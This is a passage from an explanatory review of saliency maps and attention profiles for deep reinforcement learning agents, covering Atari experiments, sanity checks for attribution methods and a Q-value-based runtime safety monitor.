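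Atari games gave a similar result. In Seaquest, the reward network depended mostly on the score display, which changes in the same frame as the reward. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, so the network had to follow the ball. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became very noisy, as the maps had suggested. They then trained PPO agents with and without the display. The table gives the score each agent earned in the real game.

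| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

The maps correctly predicted when the reward network's output would change, but not how much worse the resulting agent would be. They suggested that removing the display would do the most damage to the Seaquest agent trained on the learned reward. That agent lost 24% of its score, less than the corresponding Breakout agent (37%) or the Seaquest agent trained on the true reward (47%).

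Very different reward functions can lead to the same behavior. For example, multiplying every reward by 10 changes all the outputs but not the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states, however, may completely change what the agent does while barely altering the numbers. An ordinary saliency map treats every change in the output as equally important, so it raises many false alarms. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore convert a learned reward into a simpler but equivalent one before drawing it, and found that the result was often much easier to understand.

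## The Breakout tunnel: testing what a saliency map seems to show

Michaud and colleagues confirmed their interpretation of a reward map with handmade frames, and Hilton and colleagues confirmed theirs by editing the network. Atrey and colleagues found that such checks are rare in research on game-playing agents. They also tested three interpretations of saliency maps, starting with the Breakout tunnel, one of the best-known stories about deep reinforcement learning.

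In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Once the ball opens a gap, it can pass through and clear the top rows from behind. Trained agents often open such a tunnel, and saliency maps highlight the gap. Greydanus and colleagues reported that their agent entered a "tunneling mode" within one frame, and that the spot stayed highlighted until the tunnel was complete. Most people who see these maps conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

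### Moving the tunnel

To make this conclusion testable, Atrey and colleagues rewrite it in a standard form:

{objects} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behavior}

In Breakout, the salient bricks suggest that the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If the agent responds to tunnels in general, a tunnel in another part of the wall should be about as salient.

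They tested the prediction in Toybox, a rewritten version of several Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. Their agents, trained for 40 million steps, used A2C rather than Q-networks. Starting from a frame with a brightly highlighted tunnel, they shifted the whole wall sideways. The highlight grew stronger as the tunnel moved right and weaker as it moved left. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's distance from it might have explained this. To check, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and in another test they mirrored the entire scene. The tunnel still didn't light up as it had in the original frame.

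Atrey and colleagues conclude that the highlight depends heavily on where the tunnel is, not just on whether there is one. They support this with example maps and curves rather than a statistical test. The result is plausible, because nothing in the last layers of such a network forces it to treat left and right alike. An agent that usually breaks through on one side gains little from learning about tunnels on the other.

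The experiment measured the saliency map but did not record whether the agent sent the ball towards the moved tunnel. The agent may have done so even though the highlight had faded. The test therefore gives a strong reason not to infer a general tunnel-aiming skill from the map, but only weak evidence that the agent lacks that skill.

### Pictures the game could never draw

Computing a saliency map also involves changing something and measuring the network's response, but the change comes at a different stage. The game keeps an internal state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and draws a picture from it. The network then computes its action scores from the picture. Greydanus and colleagues blur the picture after the game has drawn it. Breakout never draws a blurred ball, whatever its internal state, so the network has never trained on such a frame, and its output there may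 be as arbitrary as a Q-value in an unfamiliar state.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the same problem for any method that disturbs the input. One remedy is to have a generative model fill in the missing part with something realistic, but then someone has to check that model too.

A game-state intervention avoids the problem by moving the objects and letting the game draw the result. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change by what each one alters.

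| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | altered | same | same | adding adversarial noise to a frame |
| Semantics-preserving | altered | altered | same | mirroring a symmetrical scene |
| Fat-hand | altered | altered | altered by accident | teleporting the player |

Testing a claim about tunnels requires a change that keeps the tunnel intact, but most saliency methods distort the input. In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that disturbs more than the experimenter meant to. Whether an intervention is fat-hand depends on the claim being tested. Shifting the wall preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle, so it is arguably fat-hand for a claim about aiming. Moving the paddle and ball along with the wall removes that objection.

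Game-state interventions need a game that researchers can edit. *OCAtari* (2023) lets them edit the original Atari games by changing the contents of the games' memory, and Jaxtari rebuilds the games with adjustable rules. Without such a tool, a researcher can sometimes paint the altered scene by hand, as Michaud and colleagues did. Interventions also work better on agents without memory, because an agent that remembers earlier frames may react to the sudden change instead of the new scene.

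### A score display that the agent depended on

The other two tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must travel along every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the player's figure, as expected, but often highlighted the score display just as strongly. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same route will reach the same place at the same score. Atrey and colleagues therefore suspected that the agent was using the score to decide where to go next.

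They changed the displayed number in four ways: resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number just as often, fixing it for the whole game, or counting down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times and compared the first 1,000 steps with ordinary play. The agent's reward changed in every version, typically because the agent died early, and it clearly did worse when the number jumped around.

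So the saliency map had revealed a real fault. A competent player doesn't need to read the score, but this agent played worse when the score display was wrong. An engineer who noticed that the map highlighted the score could have suspected the problem before anyone altered the display.

But the highlight on the score stayed much the same in all four versions, including those in which the agent did badly. For maps made by removing objects, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. For gradient maps it ranged from 0.26 to 0.29 in the three versions with reported figures, and for blur maps it was slightly negative. Atrey and colleagues call all but one of the object-map correlations insignificant, although three of the four are significant by their own p-values. This makes little practical difference, since a correlation of 0.27 accounts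 for less than 8% of the variation. Some of the correlation may also be an artefact, because they set the saliency to zero once an agent had died.

In the toy car example, the saliency map can stay the same while the behavior changes. At d = 0.5, the car drives if the marker reads 0.2 and brakes if it reads 0, but the gradient of Q(drive) is (2, 1) in both cases. A reader can tell from the map that the marker matters, but not that it is about to cause a wrong decision.

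### Enemies that look brighter when they are close

In the Amidar maps, enemies near the player also seemed brighter than distant ones. This suggests that the agent has learned to spot nearby enemies to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and compared each of the five enemies' saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved enemies closer or farther away and measured again.

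On the object maps, saliency rose as one of the five enemies came closer (a correlation of −0.28 with distance), fell slightly as another came closer (+0.12), and showed no significant relation to distance for the other three. Moving the enemies had no detectable effect on saliency for any of them.

In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer to the player, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. A viewer who noticed this pattern would have been right, since it was too consistent to be chance, although Atrey and colleagues treat the correlations as negligible. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the pattern disappeared for four of the five and weakened to −0.13 for the other. Presumably something else that goes with closeness, such as the part of the maze where player and enemy tend to meet, had made the enemies brighter. The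 samples for the four were fairly small, so the test could have missed a weak effect.

Watching more frames would not have corrected this mistake, because every frame of ordinary play contains the same misleading pattern. As in Breakout, though, the test covered only the maps. It didn't measure how well the agent avoided enemies.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

To find out how researchers use saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of map. They found 46 claims about agents' behavior, all in Atari games, in 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behavior. Only 3 of the 46 claims came with further evidence.

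Some of the claims are impossible to test as written. Zahavy and colleagues, for example, described a diver in Seaquest as noticed by their DQN but "misunderstood as an enemy". It is hard to think of an experiment that would show otherwise. Another paper explained a map from the racing game Enduro by suggesting that the agent was celebrating its victory in advance. Other claims would be easy to test, including Greydanus and colleagues' conclusion that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent.

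All three tested claims held up. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Q-network playing Ms. Pacman had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right beside the path. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. In Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues produced artificial frames which suggested that a trained agent had not learned to surface when oxygen was low. When they watched it play several games, it died mostly of suffocation.

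Three successes prove little, since researchers are more likely to publish a test that supports their explanation. The survey's percentages also depend on a handful of research groups. One 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues supplied 17 of the 46 claims, none of them tested. But the survey gives good reason to distrust explanations of this kind from before 2020. It can't show whether practice has improved since then, though *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, from 2025, still refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of saliency maps.

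### What "exploratory" leaves open

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. A map can suggest what to test, but it can't establish by itself that an agent has learned a concept or follows a strategy. Their experiments cover only two games and one kind of agent, but they support this conclusion well because a single good counterexample is enough to show that an inference is unreliable.

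This conclusion is compatible with most of the useful results from saliency maps. The maps showed researchers where to look in the cases of the planted hint, the miswired Q-network, the faulty reward function and the Amidar score display, and a separate fact or experiment then settled each question. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the criticism and tries to answer it by measuring maps systematically throughout training.

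The experiments also leave open whether the maps were at fault. When a reading of a map is wrong, either the map misrepresented the network or the viewer misinterpreted an accurate map. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that Atrey and colleagues' method can't separate the two. In Breakout, the pixels around the original tunnel may really have influenced the network as strongly as the map showed, and the only mistake may have been to infer from this that the agent aims at tunnels. Checking whether the map is accurate requires a test of faithfulness that doesn't depend on a human viewer.

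### Scrambling the network to see whether the map changes

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple way to test these maps on image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output layer back towards the input, and drew a new map after each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change, and one that doesn't change can't help anyone debug the network.

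Randomizing the network's weights changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but the maps from guided backpropagation, and from a version of Grad-CAM combined with it, barely changed even when every weight was random. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a network. This finding casts doubt on the Seaquest maps of Rosynski and colleagues, which relied on guided backpropagation.

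Integrated gradients, the method Hilton and colleagues used in CoinRun, gave a mixed result. After several stages of scrambling, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. But the signs of the scores became random almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled, so areas that had supported the answer now counted against it about half the time. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies a gradient by the input. A black pixel has the value 0, so with a black baseline it scores 0 whatever the weights are, and any brighter shape stands out against it. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone judging by eye could easily accept such a map as genuine. The warning applies less directly to CoinRun, because its maps divided the value among features of a hidden layer instead of raw pixels, and the edits to the network provided separate evidence.

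In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks had learned nothing general about digits, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network's answer had a sensible basis.

A failed check doesn't fully settle whether a saliency method works. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. In its version of the test, each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label, so a good map has to highlight the right one. Guided backpropagation did this, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. When a picture contains just one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to its outline, which makes their maps look alike. Passing the check is also limited evidence,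 since, as Sarpong and Commey note, a map can depend on the weights and still be useless for the task at hand.

### Five methods, four games and no overall winner

Huber and colleagues brought these checks to Q-networks. They trained DQNs on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared five ways of making maps by disturbing the input:

- Occlusion covers one small square at a time.
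- Noise sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- SARFA isolates the effect on the chosen action.
- RISE covers random parts of the frame many times over and averages the results.
- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses.

They applied the scrambling test to 1,000 states from each game. Most methods passed, but the blur maps hardly changed when the output layer was random. This is a serious weakness, because the output layer determines which action gets the highest Q-value.

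The cause was the formula, not the blur. The formula adds up the squared changes in all the Q-values, regardless of which action each belongs to. Suppose someone swaps the toy car's outputs, so that braking is worth 2d + m − 0.5 and driving is always worth 0.6. The car now brakes whenever it used to drive. But removing a marker reading of 0.2 still changes one of the two values by 0.2, so the marker's score is still 0.02. In a map of Q(drive) alone, the marker's score would fall from 0.2 to 0. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the blur maps became much more sensitive to the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference.

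#### Uncovering the frame, most important pixels first

Scrambling can show that a map depends on the network, but not that it highlights the right pixels. To test that, the researchers hid the whole frame and then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture, starting with the pixels the map scored highest. If the map is right, the network's output should recover quickly. They plotted the output after each step and scored the map by the area under the curve. As a baseline, they did the same with maps made of random numbers.

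They measured the Q-value of the chosen action, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and its advantage over the average action, which reflects the choice itself. They also hid the frame either with black or with random noise. The table shows which method scored highest in each test.

| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
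| Pac-Man | occlusion | SARFA | RISE | RISE |
| Breakout | LIME | LIME | LIME | RISE |
| Frostbite | occlusion | SARFA | RISE | random numbers |
| Space Invaders | LIME | SARFA | RISE | random numbers |

In two of the games, no saliency method explained the choice of action better than random numbers when noise hid the frame. The rankings are also uncertain, because scores varied greatly from state to state. Occlusion had the best score in Pac-Man, 3.08, but the standard deviation was 3.2.

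The colour a method used to hide parts of the image mattered as much as the method. In Pac-Man, occlusion with black squares scored 3.08 on the Q-value test with a black frame, while random maps scored 0.53. With grey squares, occlusion scored only 0.32, below the random maps. On the test with noise, the same change from black to grey raised its score from 0.54 to 2.98. SARFA's scores reversed in a similar way when it used blurring instead of black circles.

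Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind depends on up to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, the path between the two, how the input is disturbed, and which quantity the method divides up. Maps based on different choices address different questions, so two maps can disagree without either being wrong. The survey cites a study of six methods in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Dependence on these choices is a fault only if the researcher doesn't state them or presents the map as the one correct answer.

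In Pac-Man, covering an object with a black square deletes it because the background is also black, while a grey square adds something new. An engineer who suspects that an agent relies on the wrong object should therefore probably use black in Pac-Man, but not in a game with a bright background.

The choice between Q-value and advantage matters just as much. In the Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never highlighted the score, while all the other methods often did. A highlighted score may have no effect on the agent's moves, as with the dueling network's value map in Enduro. An engineer can check this by changing the score, as Atrey and colleagues did in Amidar.

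The benchmark has some of the weaknesses it was designed to detect. The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept those that did well on the same kind of uncovering test, though on only ten states from Pac-Man. The test also uses frames that are mostly black or mostly noise, which are very different from anything the DQNs had trained on. The networks sometimes gave a completely hidden frame a higher value than the original, so the test may partly measure how erratically they respond to unfamiliar frames. Sarpong and Commey describe a stricter test, which removes the highlighted features and trains a new network without them. This avoids unfamiliar inputs but requires a full training run for each comparison, and Huber and colleagues didn't try it.

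### An Atari console with every connection known

All of these tests are indirect because nobody knows what a trained Q-network computes. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes the dilemma. When a system is a short list of rules, as with the toy car, its mechanism is known but explaining it is trivial. Deep networks are hard to explain, and we have no known mechanism to check an explanation against.

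Maier and colleagues followed the example of a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor whose design is completely known. The tools produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised. The Atari 2600 uses a close relative of that chip, so Maier and colleagues proposed testing saliency methods on the console itself, which is complicated but whose every part engineers understand.

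Gradient methods can't normally examine a computer, because its operations jump between whole values and have no useful slope. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the console as a program that runs exactly but also supplies gradients. For each jump, the program computes a smooth substitute as well. A branch that the processor either takes or doesn't take, for example, gets a substitute that slides between the two outcomes. The program then combines them:

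output = soft + stop(hard − soft)

Here "hard" is the exact value, "soft" is the substitute, and stop(·) tells the program to treat its contents as constant when computing gradients. The two soft terms cancel, so the output equals the hard value, but the gradient is that of the soft value. A similar technique for memory makes it possible to compute which byte of a game cartridge a given pixel depends on.

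The researchers built two versions in different programming languages and compared both with the emulator DeepMind released alongside the original DQN work. Given a fixed sequence of joystick actions, both versions matched that emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on every frame, on all 64 games tested. This is strong evidence that the console runs correctly.

Maier and colleagues have checked the gradients much less thoroughly, with a demonstration on Space Invaders. The joystick moves the player's cannon, so a correct map of the joystick's influence should highlight the cannon. The ordinary gradient was 0 everywhere, which would suggest that the joystick has no effect on the screen. It was 0 because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which a tiny push on the joystick doesn't change. They then replaced this step with one that lets the cannon move by fractions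 of a pixel. All of the gradient now fell on the cannon, with a value of +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left, and 0 for up and down.

This example, where the answer was already known, confirms that a blank gradient map doesn't mean an input is irrelevant. It is less useful as a method for examining other networks, because the researchers knew which step to repair from knowing how the joystick affects the screen. Someone examining an unfamiliar network would see the blank map without having that knowledge.

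Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked any saliency methods on the console, and have not studied a trained agent. Their gradients show how the game produces its picture, but an engineer trying to prevent accidents wants to know how a Q-network uses that picture. For a trained agent, the closest substitute for a known answer is still a planted cue, such as Greydanus and colleagues' hint pixels. This can test whether a map highlights the planted cue, but not whether it misses another one.

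## Attention measured through training: the Breakout agents that depended on bricks

Researchers can also check saliency maps without planting a cue, by letting agents train normally, using the maps to find which objects each agent depends on, and then altering those objects to see whether the score falls. Charlotte Beylier, Hannah Selder and three colleagues did this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which they posted in November 2025 and later published in a journal. They tested Q-networks alongside actor-critic agents, so their work is the most direct test of whether attribution on a Q-network can point to a weakness that doesn't show in the score.

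### From a map to a percentage

Earlier researchers had compared maps from different stages of training, but by eye and at fewer than a dozen points. The team wanted a number that a program could record throughout training. They first labelled the objects in each game. In Breakout these are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score display.

The program then runs layer-wise relevance propagation in two stages. The first stage divides the output among the 512 units of the last hidden layer and keeps the units that account for most of it. The second stage starts from each of those units in turn and traces its relevance back to the pixels. For each object o, the program adds up the relevance of the object's pixels, weights the sum by the relevance of the unit, and averages over a set of frames:

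h(o) = average over frames of Σ_k [ R_k · Σ_p R_p,k ]

Here R_k is the relevance of unit k, R_p,k is the share of that unit's relevance that reaches pixel p, and the inner sum covers the pixels of o. Suppose two units matter, with relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. If 90% of the first unit's relevance falls on the bricks and 15% of the second's does, the bricks get 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60 of the total relevance.

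The paper calls these percentages an attention profile and calls a series of profiles taken during training an attention trajectory. "Attention" here means only a share of the relevance, and the networks have no attention mechanism.

The team used the same 50 frames for every measurement so that any change in the profile would come from the network, not the frames. When they used new frames from each stage of training instead, the timing of some changes shifted, but the final profiles for Breakout were similar.

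The percentages normally leave out the background, and adding up pixels favours large objects. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), an earlier version of the work, averaged the relevance over an object's pixels instead. In a later check with a simple Pong game, doubling the size of the ball substantially raised its share of the relevance before the agent had learned anything. A figure of 60% for a whole wall of bricks is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and the useful comparison is between agents measured on the same objects.

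### Four algorithms and a wall of bricks

The team trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO. QR-DQN is a Q-network that predicts 50 quantiles of the return for each action instead of one average. All the agents had the same layers up to the output.

Early in training, attention in all four kinds of agent moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. Later, attention in the DQN and QR-DQN agents returned to the bricks until they received about 60% of it, while in the A2C and PPO agents the bricks' share stayed at about 20%.

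This barely showed in the scores. DQN levelled off at about 200 points, but QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400, so there was no reason to prefer QR-DQN or PPO over the other by score.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks, which does not affect how the game works. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. As a control, the researchers altered the score display and the colour of the surrounding wall, which had no measurable effect on any agent. The profile had separated the fragile agents from the robust ones, and it could have done so before the colour test.

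The profiles also differed between algorithms in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. The team measured the separation with a statistic, R, which compares the distances between profiles from the same algorithm with the distances between profiles from different algorithms. An R of 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. R ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pacman, with p = 0.01 in every game, the lowest value possible with the test's 99 random shuffles. Each algorithm therefore has a characteristic profile, but these results do not show that the profile predicts a weakness in those games.

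#### Why the Q-networks might depend on bricks

One possible reason is the replay buffer, which lets a DQN train on the same record many times. A rare but informative arrangement of bricks may therefore have a lasting influence. A2C and PPO train on recent experience and then discard it.

To test this, the team trained DQNs with replay buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 records. The bricks' share of attention rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. The agents with small buffers scored about the same as the others but coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer can't be the whole explanation. Each result is an average over only three agents.

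This is better evidence than the comparison between algorithms, because the agents differ in only one setting and the profile and the fragility still change together. The DQNs with small buffers also gave the bricks a share close to that of A2C and PPO, even though they output Q-values. This counts against the explanation that bricks get a large share in any Q-network simply because of what its output means. A Q-value in Breakout has to reflect the points still to come, which depend on how many bricks are left, while an agent that outputs action probabilities has less need of that information.

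#### The same result with other maps

The team repeated the measurement with three other saliency methods, using five agents per algorithm. The methods were plain gradients, a method that disturbs the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a frame. All three also assigned the bricks a large share of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN.

The saliency methods' results differed more for the robust agents. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO than the other methods did, perhaps because its blurry maps spread relevance from the ball or the score display into the bricks. An engineer who used only SmoothGrad might have raised a false alarm about agents that recolouring barely affected.

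### Red bricks that did no harm

Two other studies also recoloured the bricks, and their DQNs lost no points. Blüml and colleagues made all the bricks red as one of their variations on Atari games, and so did Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. Both studies also tried making the paddle and ball red. The table gives the average scores, leaving out the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of the games. i-DQN, M-DQN and C51 are variants of the DQN.

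| Agent | Training frames | Normal colours | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| M-DQN | 200 million | 284 | 261 | 15 |
| i-DQN | 200 million | 259 | 103 | 8 |
| C51 | 200 million | 41 | 23 | 2 |
| PPO | 200 million | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| DQN | 40 million | 177 | 277 | 14 |
| C51 | 40 million | 379 | 345 | 13 |
| PPO | 40 million | 290 | 306 | 52 |

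PPO withstood the change to red bricks in both studies, as the attention profiles suggest. Among the Q-networks, only i-DQN clearly lost a large part of its score. C51's drop from 41 to 23 could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. So Q-networks in general don't lose much of their score when the bricks change colour.

These results don't directly contradict the attention profiles, because nobody measured the profiles of these agents, which may have depended less on the bricks. The colour may matter too. Atari agents usually receive grey frames, so a new colour reaches the network only as a change in brightness, and a red that converts to nearly the same shades of grey as the original colours would change the input only slightly.

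Some evidence for this second explanation comes from a different task. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) trained 247 PPO agents, each with its own combination of grey shades, to point at or follow a target with a simulated arm, and then changed the shades. The agents coped best when the order of brightness stayed the same, for example when the target remained darker than the background. Agents trained with black objects on a black background did best in training and were among the first to fail when the shades changed. If Q-networks behave similarly, a tester who tries only one new colour could easily pick a harmless one.

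In the last column of the table, red paddles and balls ruined nearly every agent's performance, including that of the DQN that had coped with red bricks. For PPO, this is consistent with most of its attention being on objects other than the bricks. But if the DQNs in the table resembled those in the attention study, the ball, paddle and score display together had only about 40% of the attention, and recolouring the ball and paddle still cut the DQN's score by 97%. So a small share of attention doesn't guarantee that an object is safe to change.

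### Two balls in Pong

In a second test, the team checked whether attention matches what an agent does. They built three versions of Pong and trained A2C agents, not Q-networks, on each. The first version had a single ball. The second added another ball that gave no reward. In the third, the extra ball passed through the opponent, and the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it.

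During training, the agent attended first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and last to its own paddle. Its score improved at about the time it started attending to its own paddle.

In the final profiles of 50 agents per version, agents attended most to the extra ball when it was rewarded and to the original ball when the extra one was not. The two groups were almost completely separated (R = 0.97, p = 0.01), though the unrewarded ball still received a noticeable share of attention.

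To find out whether this affected behavior, the researchers used a test that Beylier and colleagues had designed for the 2024 study. Beylier and colleagues generated 100 pairs of trajectories in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, farther apart than the length of the paddle, so that the agent could hit only one. In the newer study, the researchers tested 20 agents from each version. The agents most often hit the ball that had more attention, and those trained with the unrewarded ball sometimes still went for it.

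This result is useful because an engineer would want to know that an agent chases a worthless ball, and the profile gave a hint of it. The cause is less clear. The team presents the chasing as an unintended strategy that comes from the reward design, but the agents may have confused the two balls. One ball was nearly white and the other yellow, and the program converted the frames to grey. The usual conversion formula gives them brightness levels of about 236 and 226 out of 255, a faint difference.

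That also weakens one of the controls. The team trained more agents with the balls' colours swapped, got the same preferences, and concluded that the agents had learned which ball mattered and weren't responding to its colour. But if the balls look almost the same in grey, swapping their colours changes very little.

### Buttons that stayed in one place

The third test used PPO agents that control the muscles of a simulated arm. In one task, a screen shows which of several buttons to press. The agent receives an image of the scene and proprioception, which is information about the arm itself, such as joint angles and forces.

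The profiles showed more attention to proprioception than to vision. The researchers suspected that this was because the buttons never moved. An agent could read the screen and then move its arm to a memorised position without using the image of the buttons, but this strategy would fail if a button were moved.

They trained ten new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random and compared them with ten agents trained on fixed buttons. After 50 million steps, the agents trained with moving buttons attended to the buttons significantly more (p = 0.009). The groups differed by 1.31 standard deviations, which is a large difference. When they measured attention with plain gradients instead of relevance propagation, the difference was in the same direction but the test was inconclusive.

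However, the agents with moving buttons did much worse, scoring −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons. The team attributes this to the task being harder, which seems right, but the difference in performance makes the profiles harder to compare. One group had learned its task and the other mostly hadn't, and that alone could change how relevance is distributed.

The experiment also leaves out the most direct check, which is to move the buttons and test the agents that had trained with fixed ones. If those agents had reached for the old positions, this would have confirmed the fault, as recolouring did in Breakout. The result shows that moving the buttons during training changes the profile. This supports the explanation that the agents memorised positions, but it doesn't show how badly the original agents would have failed.

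### How far the Breakout result reaches

The Breakout experiment compared 40 agents, but they came from only four algorithms, and agents trained with the same algorithm behaved alike. Two algorithms produced agents with high attention to bricks and two produced agents with low attention, and only the high-attention agents were fragile. If two of the four algorithms were fragile by chance, they would be the two with high attention one time in six. The algorithms also differ in many other ways, including their learning rules and settings, and any of these differences could affect both attention and fragility. The buffer experiment reduces this worry for DQN but doesn't remove it, because the buffer could also affect attention and fragility separately.

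An engineer usually has to judge one particular agent, often after the algorithm has been chosen. It would help the engineer to know whether, among ten DQNs with identical settings, those that attend most to bricks lose the most points. The paper gives averages for each algorithm, which don't show this.

The method also depends on people to label the objects. An unlabelled cue gets no percentage, however much the agent relies on it. For the toy car at d = 0.5 and m = 0.2, relevance propagation assigns 83% to the distance and 17% to the roadside marker. If the engineer had labelled only the distance, the profile would show 100% for the distance and hide the fault. The team acknowledges that labels can also miss relations such as distances and speeds, which don't belong to any one group of pixels.

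People chose the perturbation as well. A large share for the bricks doesn't show whether the network depends on their colour, their position or how many are left. The team changed the colour and found a severe weakness. If they had made all the bricks red and got the scores in the table above, they might have concluded that the profile was a false alarm. The result is therefore open to Atrey and colleagues' objection that a map can fit many explanations, although here, unlike in most of the claims they reviewed, an experiment could have contradicted the explanation.

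#### Writing the forecast down first

In a stricter test, the researchers would register their predictions before changing anything. They might predict that every agent with more than 40% of its attention on the bricks will lose at least half its score when the bricks change to any of five listed shades, and that every agent with less than 25% will lose less than a tenth. They would make similar predictions for the ball, the paddle and the score display. Someone else would then test every change, including those expected to have no effect, and report all the results.

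The registered forecast would keep the researchers from choosing the colour, the threshold or the object after seeing the scores. It would also produce a count of false alarms and missed faults, which the present study doesn't provide. The DQN lost 97% of its score when the paddle and ball were red, which suggests that setting the threshold for concern at a large share of attention could miss many faults.

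The forecasts should also be compared with simpler ones. Someone who knew only that the agent was a DQN, and had seen one other DQN fail, might have predicted the Breakout result just as well. With four labelled objects, an engineer could skip the maps and recolour each object in turn. Attention profiles would save the most work in settings with hundreds of objects and many ways to change each one, but labelling the objects by hand is also hardest there.

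## Predicting a failure while the agent runs

An attention profile describes what an agent depends on in general. To estimate the chance that the current run will fail, engineers use a runtime monitor, a separate program that tracks the agent as it acts. The ensemble score in CoinRun was one such monitor, and the robots with fallback controllers relied on similar estimates. Other monitors use Q-values, saliency maps or signals inside the network. An audit from September 2026 tested whether access to a network's internal signals improves a monitor's predictions.

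### A monitor that reads only Q-values

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) describes a monitor for Q-networks. The monitor uses the Q-values at each step and a collection of test runs, some of which ended in a safety violation. It doesn't need the network's weights or training data.

Exact Q-values rarely repeat, so the monitor sorts states into groups. It divides each Q-value by a bucket size b and rounds up:

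bucket = ⌈Q(s, a) / b⌉

Two states belong to the same group if their buckets match for every action. With b = 0.5, the toy car's values of 0.7 for driving and 0.6 for braking become 1.4 and 1.2. Both round up to 2, so the state is in group (2, 2). If driving were worth 0.56, the car would brake, but the state would still be in group (2, 2). A bucket size of 0.1 would separate these two cases, but it would also create many more groups. Zolfagharian and colleagues found that the monitor became less accurate when the buckets were very large or very small. The best size also depends on the scale of the rewards.

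The monitor represents an episode as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every group the agent has visited so far, regardless of order. A random forest learns which rows come from unsafe episodes. It contains many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent has visited group (3, 2). Each tree trains on a different random sample of the episodes, and the forest averages the trees' estimates of the chance of a violation.

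While the agent runs, the monitor updates the estimate at every step and puts a 95% confidence interval around it:

average ± 1.96 · σ / √m

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trees' estimates and m is the number of trees. The alarm goes off when the upper end of the interval reaches 0.5. Suppose 100 trees give an average of 0.45 with σ = 0.3. The interval runs from 0.39 to 0.51, so the alarm goes off even though the average is below 0.5.

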